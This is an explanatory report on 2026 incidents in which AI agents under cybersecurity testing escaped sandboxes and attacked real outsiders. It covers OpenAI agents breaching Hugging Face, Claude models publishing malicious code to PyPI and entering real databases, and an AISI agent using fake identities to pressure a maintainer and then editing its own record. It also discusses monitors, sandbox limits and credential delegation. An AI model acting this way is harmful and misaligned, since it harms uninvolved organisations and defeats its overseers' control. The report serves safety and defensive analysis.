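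The incident also affected other outsiders, none of whom had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In an update to its first report, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

The investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the break-in could not have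 improved the agents' scores.

A security team designing a sandbox might have listed the solutions as the thing to protect and kept them well away from the agents, but that would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues found.

### Who detected the break-in

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also said that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two teams made contact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeated both statements. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models attacking another company.

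The August technical report describes a smaller role for OpenAI. The alert on 19 July concerned accounts on OpenAI's own package server, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before the alert and had already announced it publicly. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The connection became clear on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

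Press accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI discovered the breach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* cites Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, as saying that staff did not realise the models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the technical report, staff realised this only three days after the disclosure, following an alert of their own. Forlini (2026) comes closer to that timeline, reporting in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

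The accounts differ more on the warnings before July. OpenAI's first account mentioned none of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that staff did not notice the agents' collusion for weeks, whereas OpenAI's August documents show that one team saw signs of it about two weeks after the first message. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the article published with it says "should have". "Should have" is fairer, because OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access and, later, an agent-controlled server.

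Hugging Face's accounts also differ in emphasis. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts, and says that connecting several signals revealed the break-in. The later post-mortem was more critical. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, it found that several security tools had produced signals, but the company did not give them a high enough priority or combine them in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. The post-mortem, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, says the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any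 day.

No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of its detection. Wijk and colleagues had unusual access to the agents' records, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. The admissions in the August report are credible because they embarrass the company, but it is harder to judge whether they are complete.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for agents in that research environment. It then removed the package server from the environment and required all work there to run in micro virtual machines.

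In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that any single part may fail. Agents doing high-risk work have two sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the wider group of machines. They may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents can still contact, and restricting changes to network rules so that a compromised machine cannot open a new way out.

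The company also extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each word or fragment, then passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 27 June alert had ranked as serious enough, this rule would have required the on-call staff to have a much better reason for letting the test continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a smaller company may find it hard to copy.

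OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Not all of this was a response to the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also preparing Astra, a model it believed might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance.

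### A sandbox is only as strong as the model is weak

OpenAI had validated the sandbox before the incident. It may well have been adequate for earlier models that could not find new flaws in a package server. It became inadequate when more capable models arrived, although nobody had weakened it. A company that describes an agent as "sandboxed" should therefore record which model it tested the sandbox against, and test again when the model changes.

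The danger also grows with the number of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. In practice, agents that run on the same model are not independent. One agent's discovery could also help hundreds of others through the message board, so isolating the agents from each other was as important as isolating them from outside systems.

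A sandbox can quickly become less protective. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. Web browsers use such sandboxes to protect users' computers from hostile pages, and the travel agent's laptop relies on one.

A model that can escape a sandbox won't necessarily try. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the tests copied a failure that OpenAI already knew about, and Astra might behave differently in a situation nobody has thought to simulate. A model that can escape but rarely tries may be safer than a weaker one that keeps trying,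 but its operator is then relying on the model's behaviour instead of the sandbox.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions another pre-release OpenAI model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also disclosed incidents in which models under test acted on real outside systems.

### The case for isolation

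Some security experts are more hopeful because they think the companies involved in the summer's incidents neglected basic precautions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they believe closer monitoring could have given early warning, and air-gapped tests, on machines with no connection to an outside network, could have kept the models off the internet. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, said the companies "don't monitor what's happening".

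Much of the evidence supports using an air gap. It would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents would have had no route to it. ExploitGym needs packages, but people can copy these onto the test machines beforehand. This takes effort and slows research whenever somebody has forgotten a package, but that is a modest burden for a test in which a model is told to behave like a hacker with its safeguards off.

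Individual controls also worked. One agent had taken control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet only through the permitted package server. At Modal, agents gained full control inside a customer's container, but Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers stayed intact. The agents could still use that container to attack Hugging Face because it had outbound network access.

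Some of the failures had ordinary causes. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container on OpenAI's systems because the host machine's kernel had a recently published flaw. Faster patching might have prevented that escape, which did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. NemoClaw's results in Pirch and colleagues' tests also support the case for isolation.

The evidence for monitoring is weaker because it comes from tests after the event. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software it gives customers' agents could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using knowledge of this incident, so this attack was easier for them to detect than a new kind would be. An alert also helps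 only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the test.

Isolation is still worth building, and an air gap is the right choice for testing dangerous abilities. If an agent needs some connections, the people running it should treat each one as a possible way out, put a second barrier behind it, and have a person or program ready to stop the run.

### Agents that need real websites

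An AI agent that books travel cannot work behind an air gap, because it needs to look up current fares and send an airline the traveller's name and payment details. OpenAI's stored copies of web pages would not be enough either, because the agent could read a fare on a stored page but could not book a seat through it.

A sandbox can still help this agent. Its operator could start a fresh virtual machine for each trip, put only the necessary documents in it and delete it afterwards. A malicious fare calculator could do little to the user's laptop, and a false note from one trip could not affect the next unless the agent stored its memory outside the virtual machine. The operator could also limit connections to three airlines and a payment company, which would stop the agent from emailing a passport scan to a thief.

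The short list of sites can make the agent's task impossible, for example if all three airlines are sold out. The OpenAI agent that could not open its spreadsheet files also had an impossible task. A less persistent model would probably report the problem, but a more persistent one might look for a way around the list. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, and the operator of a travel agent can at least instruct it to do the same.

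If the operator instead permits the whole web, the network rules offer little protection. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents relayed information through ordinary public tools, such as sites for sharing text or taking screenshots of web pages. As noze points out, such traffic does not trigger alarms based on a site's reputation, because the sites are legitimate.

An agent can also harm outsiders without leaving its sandbox. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research project had web access through a controlled gateway. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake and used them to create content on the site. The gateway allowed these requests, so the agents did not need to break out of the sandbox.

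The same is true of the travel agent's worst mistakes. A network rule that lets the agent reach the airline's website also lets it buy a $4,000 ticket instead of a $650 one, or make ten reservations instead of one. To prevent these mistakes, the operator needs limits on the payment card and the airline account, because the sandbox controls only which sites the agent can contact.

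## Is an agent low-risk if all its data is fake?

An AI agent that holds only fake data can still cause serious harm if it can reach real systems, because it may harm people who have nothing to do with the test. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations while working on exercises about fictional ones. Agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people.

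### What dummy data protects

The argument for treating an agent as low-risk when all its data is fake is that it has no secrets to leak and no working passwords to misuse, so an attacker who hijacks it gains nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same reasoning about hacking tests, where a practice network may appear low-risk because it contains only fictional scenarios.

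Fake data makes an agent low-risk for data theft, because an agent without private data lacks one of the three powers in Willison's lethal trifecta. But calling the agent low-risk overall assumes that it can harm only what is inside the test. That is true if the agent cannot reach anything else. If it can, fake data protects only the agent's operator.

Suppose a company tests its travel agent on an airline's public website, using a made-up passenger and a test card number. The company cannot lose a passport scan or any money. The airline will refuse the card, but by then the agent may have reserved a seat in the invented name. Running the test a thousand times could make that many seats unavailable to real customers.

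Real cases of this kind have been minor so far. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its services. An agent could do any of these things without holding anything worth stealing.

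The label "dummy data" also describes only the data an agent starts with. In several of the incidents below, agents found and used strangers' live credentials. From then on, the agents had real access, although their operators still thought of them as working with invented data.

### An open connection that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

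All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, the testing company. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Neither company noticed until the review. The models ran without cyber classifiers, though they had their usual safety training.

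Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software, because it expected the fictional company's systems to install it. The code was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

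When Mythos 5 published the code, it had not chosen this vendor and had no information that the vendor existed. A list of the exercise's targets would therefore have omitted the organisation this run harmed most. The damage could have been much worse if ordinary programmers had installed the package before PyPI removed it.

The remaining run involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

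A fourth incident came to light in August, when Anthropic staff collecting records for the evaluation organisation METR to examine found transcripts that the company's first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

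Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, but they can go unnoticed for a long time. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

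### A fictional company with a real domain

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional medium-sized company. Irregular says its engineers invented the company's name and checked that it was not in use, but missed a real organisation's little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target. According to Anthropic, the prompts did not say which systems were off limits.

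The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they attacked the real website, which Irregular says lacked several common protections. Checking the name at the design stage would not always be enough, because somebody can register a matching domain later. Irregular now plans to repeat such checks before each run.

Models from several developers attacked the same site. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it found. When Opus 4.7 entered its victim's system, it found suspicious user accounts that Anthropic thinks other AI agents had left behind. There may therefore be fewer victims than disclosures, but at least one small organisation was broken into repeatedly.

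Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario and says the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A coincidence of names cannot explain the malicious package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 addresses. The open internet connection can explain all of these incidents, so it is the more important fault.

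Meta's case also involved Irregular. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model, version 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems.

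US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta two days later to demand an explanation. She goes too far in suggesting that the models launched the summer's attacks without any relevant instructions, because their prompts included instructions to break into something. But she correctly points out that the organisations attacked had no knowledge of the tests and no role in them. They bore some of the risk of a test they had never agreed to, while the developer received the results.

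Google's similar incidents became public only in September. According to a report that Willison quotes, its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the others. Google had known since July but did not consider the incidents worth disclosing, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised that a company was real. A company may still want to know that an outside agent has guessed its passwords, even if the agent then stopped.

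### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

AISI, a UK government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. They ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

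AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also wrote to people directly and planted instructions that it expected other AI agents to follow. The maintainer rejected the code.

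Sol's two actions were less serious. It used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and nobody appears to have contacted it.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But a volunteer had to deal with a deception campaign, and the agent briefly gained access to a suspicious user's isolated test system, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

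Faults in the exercise contributed to the misbehavior in some runs, where a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even when it had what it needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it included no rules for using the open internet.

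### Why the rates are not comparable

AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and Sol in 35. Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This is a large difference. If the ten runs had been drawn at random from the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and Sol, the chance that at most one was Sol's would have been less than 2%. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used, so a single unusual run may have led to several others.

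Anthropic's review found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate at AISI was roughly 5,000 times as high, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of its test, including failed attempts. The attempt to corrupt the open-source project, which AISI considers its most serious case, probably would not have counted under Anthropic's definition.

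The runs also differed. AISI's agents all had internet access and all faced variants of one difficult task. Anthropic's total covers many tasks and models, and includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even if it solved its task without finding the connection. Anthropic has not said how many of those runs used Mythos 5, so nobody can compare the same model's rate across the two sets of runs.

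The searches also differed. AISI could combine automated scanning with expert reading of 122 runs. Anthropic relied on an automated search for its first review, which missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, so its rate is best read as covering only the break-ins it found. A travel agent in ordinary use isn't told to hack, so neither rate estimates how often it would misbehave.

### How the models treated signs of reality

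In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the main fault was in the test and not in the models' behaviour. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In a longer assessment, available by 10 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

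The assessment found that the models showed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. To study these faults, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed what the models could see and watched what they did next.

| Model | How it treated signs that its target was real | What stopped it in the original run | What made it stop in replays |
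|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise, with one brief period of doubt | It ran out of its token budget | Anthropic did not test this |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it | It lost access to the system | A clear notice that it had no permission |
| Mythos 5 | Repeatedly explained the evidence away | The session timed out | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet |
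| Research model | Tested the evidence, decided that it was in a replica of the internet, and later recognised a real company | Its own decision | A statement that the situation was real, or permission to abandon the task |

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most troubling. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the system responses from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It could evidently recognise the signs but seldom did so once it was committed to its plan.

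Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays starting just before it chose the attack on PyPI, adding such evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the additions. It abandoned that line of attack only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

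Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to contact only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three more turns came in between. An operator who states the rules once, at the start of a run that lasts hundreds of turns, therefore can't count on them to hold throughout.

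Opus 4.7 responded more to messages about permission than to evidence that the company was real. It tried to access the real company's website in about 69% of unmodified replays, and evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, mostly for harmless reading, and a forceful message from the operator reduced it to zero. The model almost never raised the question of authorisation itself, but when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

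The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July account, but in replays from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may have had many chances to stop, so this does not mean it would usually have continued forever. Still, Anthropic's early suggestion that more advanced models might respond more appropriately depended heavily on one fortunate run.

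The research model did much better when researchers changed its instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty. It always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times. A working way to quit may therefore be one of the easiest safeguards to add to an agent, including one that books travel and finds that its permitted airlines have sold out.

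### How fiction can weaken a model's restraint

A model's safety training is one of the safeguards that keep an agent from harming people. A fictional setting can weaken that safeguard, because a model has less reason to hold back if it concludes that nobody is real. Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but it went ahead after concluding that the internet was simulated.

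Anthropic later built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had treated something about the situation as fake. Sometimes Mythos 5 treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

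Replays of the research model's incident support the same conclusion. The model always stopped when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they inserted a statement that the target was simulated.

These results probably exaggerate how often models would cause harm elsewhere. In the simulated exercise, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. A false belief that the setting was fake also cannot explain every case, since Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company. But the results undermine the idea that a fictional setting makes an agent safer, because such a setting can make harmful actions more likely without making their consequences any less real.

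Training may contribute, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and its models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was not real. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was right that it was in a sandbox, but the same habit would be dangerous in an AI agent that books travel and mistakes a live website for a test.

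Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it found that it had left out some training environments that teach a model to accept failure. It left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees preferred the version trained without them. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, and its newer models show less biased reasoning.

Invented data could act as a cue in the same way. If a passenger has an obviously false name and a well-known test card number, an agent booking travel has good reason to think its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's experiments did not test this, and most ordinary tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone. Still, the experiments suggest a simple precaution of telling the agent truthfully which parts of a test are invented and which are real.

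The belief that an environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Operator error, model behaviour or missing monitoring

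The case for blaming the operators is straightforward. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. Willison was not surprised by AISI's results, because the institute had run its tests with open internet access and with cyber classifiers disabled.

Operator error explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why some models attacked them and others held back. In Anthropic's replays of the point where Mythos 5 chose its attack on PyPI, Mythos 5 declined to proceed only about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined. The circumstances were identical, so the difference must come from the models. These results seem to conflict with Irregular's statement that its main incident reveals nothing notable about the behaviour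 of any specific model.

The newest models were not always better. Opus 5 almost always attacked the target's neighbours at the point where the research model had begun to do so. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that behaved well in one incident would have behaved well in another.

The incidents lasted as long as they did because monitoring was missing. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers after three days and contained the incident within about an hour. Catching it even then was partly luck, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring. Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents for months before anyone checked them for break-ins.

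Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the classifiers would also have blocked the exercises as soon as they processed the instructions. The filter that checks actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch all of these incidents, though it designed them after discovering the first three. The monitors check for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a sandbox, which are easier to distinguish from legitimate hacking.

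These explanations are compatible. The operator could have prevented the harm by closing the connection or watching the run, and the developer could have prevented it by training the model to stop. Of these measures, an organisation that uses someone else's model controls only the first two.

### The case for realistic tests

Evaluators have good reasons to make tests realistic. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a test that underestimates the model's abilities could lead to the release of a dangerous product. Real attackers can use the internet, and Irregular argues that without controlled access to it, some scenarios lose the realism that makes them useful. AISI likewise wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

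Tests also need to be realistic to measure a model's behaviour. If a test is obviously fake, a model may misbehave because it recognises that the test is fake, or behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic says its pre-release assessments did not reveal how serious Mythos 5's misbehaviour could be. None of those assessments included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

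But a test can be realistic without exposing strangers to it. Agents that need tools can get them from a limited set of approved sources, and evaluators can simulate the people an agent might try to deceive. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations and is now adding fine-grained controls to its hacking exercises. Its staff will have to justify any internet access instead of granting it by default. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

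Irregular's change will make some of its results less realistic, and it may have to reopen limited access later. Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, which leaves little time to check every connection or read many transcripts. Developers who want both realism and containment may have to give evaluators more time.

### Should "test" count as a lower category?

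A test is safer than ordinary use in some ways, because it involves no customers, the operator can stop it at any moment, and dummy data removes the risk of leaking secrets. But in a test of hacking ability, the operator also runs an unreleased model whose abilities nobody yet knows, tells it to attack something, and switches off some of its safeguards. These risks are acceptable only because network controls contain the agent, so the operator can't safely relax those controls on the grounds that it is only a test.

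The risk to outsiders depends mainly on what the agent can reach.

| Test | What is invented | What is real | Who could suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent works on stored copies of airline pages, with no network | The passenger, the card and the bookings | The machine it runs on | The operator, unless the agent escapes |
| The travel agent uses a practice website that the airline provides | The passenger, the card and the bookings | The airline's test system | The airline, which has agreed to the test |
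| The travel agent uses the airline's public website | The passenger and the card | The website and its seats | The airline and other travellers |
| A hacking agent has open internet access | The target network and the flag | Everything else online | Anyone |

All four tests use dummy data, so a company could reasonably relax its privacy rules for each. Only the first two justify lighter controls on the agent's actions towards outsiders, and the first does so only if the sandbox is strong enough to contain the model.

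The European Union now has to decide how much the label "test" matters in law. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to identify and limit the dangers those models create, but exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (The Next Web, 2026).

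Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments that Euronews collected. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act does not cover the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

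Scannell's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to let developers experiment before they have a product. But it would leave the AI Office unable to act on some of the most serious incidents so far, because they all happened before release or in special configurations. The Commission's reading protects outsiders better, but the Commission has to explain how an accidental escape puts a model on the market. The 2025 paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* had already warned researchers not to assume that the Act's exceptions would cover their work.

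The European Commission could open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

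If the Commission's reading prevails, a test would lose its exemption as soon as it affects someone outside the test. Because developers cannot know in advance which runs will do this, they would have to contain and monitor every run that could reach the internet as if the law already applied to it.

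## What changes when an agent holds live credentials or money?

An agent that holds live credentials or money can do serious damage without breaking into anything, because the services it contacts already accept its requests. Even a sandbox that works perfectly may not prevent this. The severity of the damage depends mostly on what the credentials permit and how quickly someone can revoke them.

### A confused deputy with an airline account

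The confused deputy problem is older than AI agents. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could choose where it saved its debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

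Now suppose an employee gives the travel agent access to a frequent-flyer account with 80,000 miles and a saved card. A malicious hotel review contains an instruction to spend the miles on a ticket for a stranger, and the agent submits the booking. The airline runs its usual checks.

| What the airline checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the session valid? | Yes, the employee logged in this morning |
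| Is the device familiar? | Yes, it is the employee's own laptop |
| May members book for other people? | Yes |
| Does the account have enough miles? | Yes |

Every check gives the correct result, so the airline issues the ticket and logs a valid user doing something the account permits. None of the checks covers who wanted the ticket, and the airline could not find out anyway, because the review that hijacked the agent is on another company's website. A hijacked agent may even look less suspicious than a thief with a stolen password, who would probably log in from a new device.

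If the employee disputes the booking, both sides can honestly disagree. In security engineering, non-repudiation means being able to prove later who authorised a transaction. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post about agents and identity, warns that people who share credentials with agents create gaps in accountability, which matter most in areas such as finance and health records.

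If the agent had its own login, the airline's log would record that the agent made the booking, but not whether it was following instructions from the employee or from the review.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the user's own logged-in browser session. This works on almost any website because the site's operator doesn't have to cooperate or even know that an agent is present. But the agent gets all of the user's access, including to other accounts open in the same browser. NIST makes the same criticism of agents that run under an employee's account on a laptop, since they can impersonate the employee and have much broader access than their task requires.

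A stored key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it is allowed to use a service. NIST notes that a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. A key also usually gives access to everything the service offers, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Unprotected keys are a particular problem with agents such as OpenClaw, which can read files on the machine where they run. If an agent can read its own key, a hostile web page may be able to make it send the key to an attacker.

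With a delegated token, the user logs in on the service's own site and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token that carries only those permissions and expires after a set time, so the agent never learns the password. The most common standard for this is OAuth 2.0. Its traditional permissions can be broad. For example, permission to "manage bookings" might cover both choosing a seat and cancelling the flight. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, such as a single payment of up to $700 to one airline.

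Most tokens still work for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove, with each request, that it also holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief can't use the token alone. The protection fails if the agent can read the key too, so the key should be kept out of the agent's reach. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, which its operator can revoke and which appears in the audit trail.

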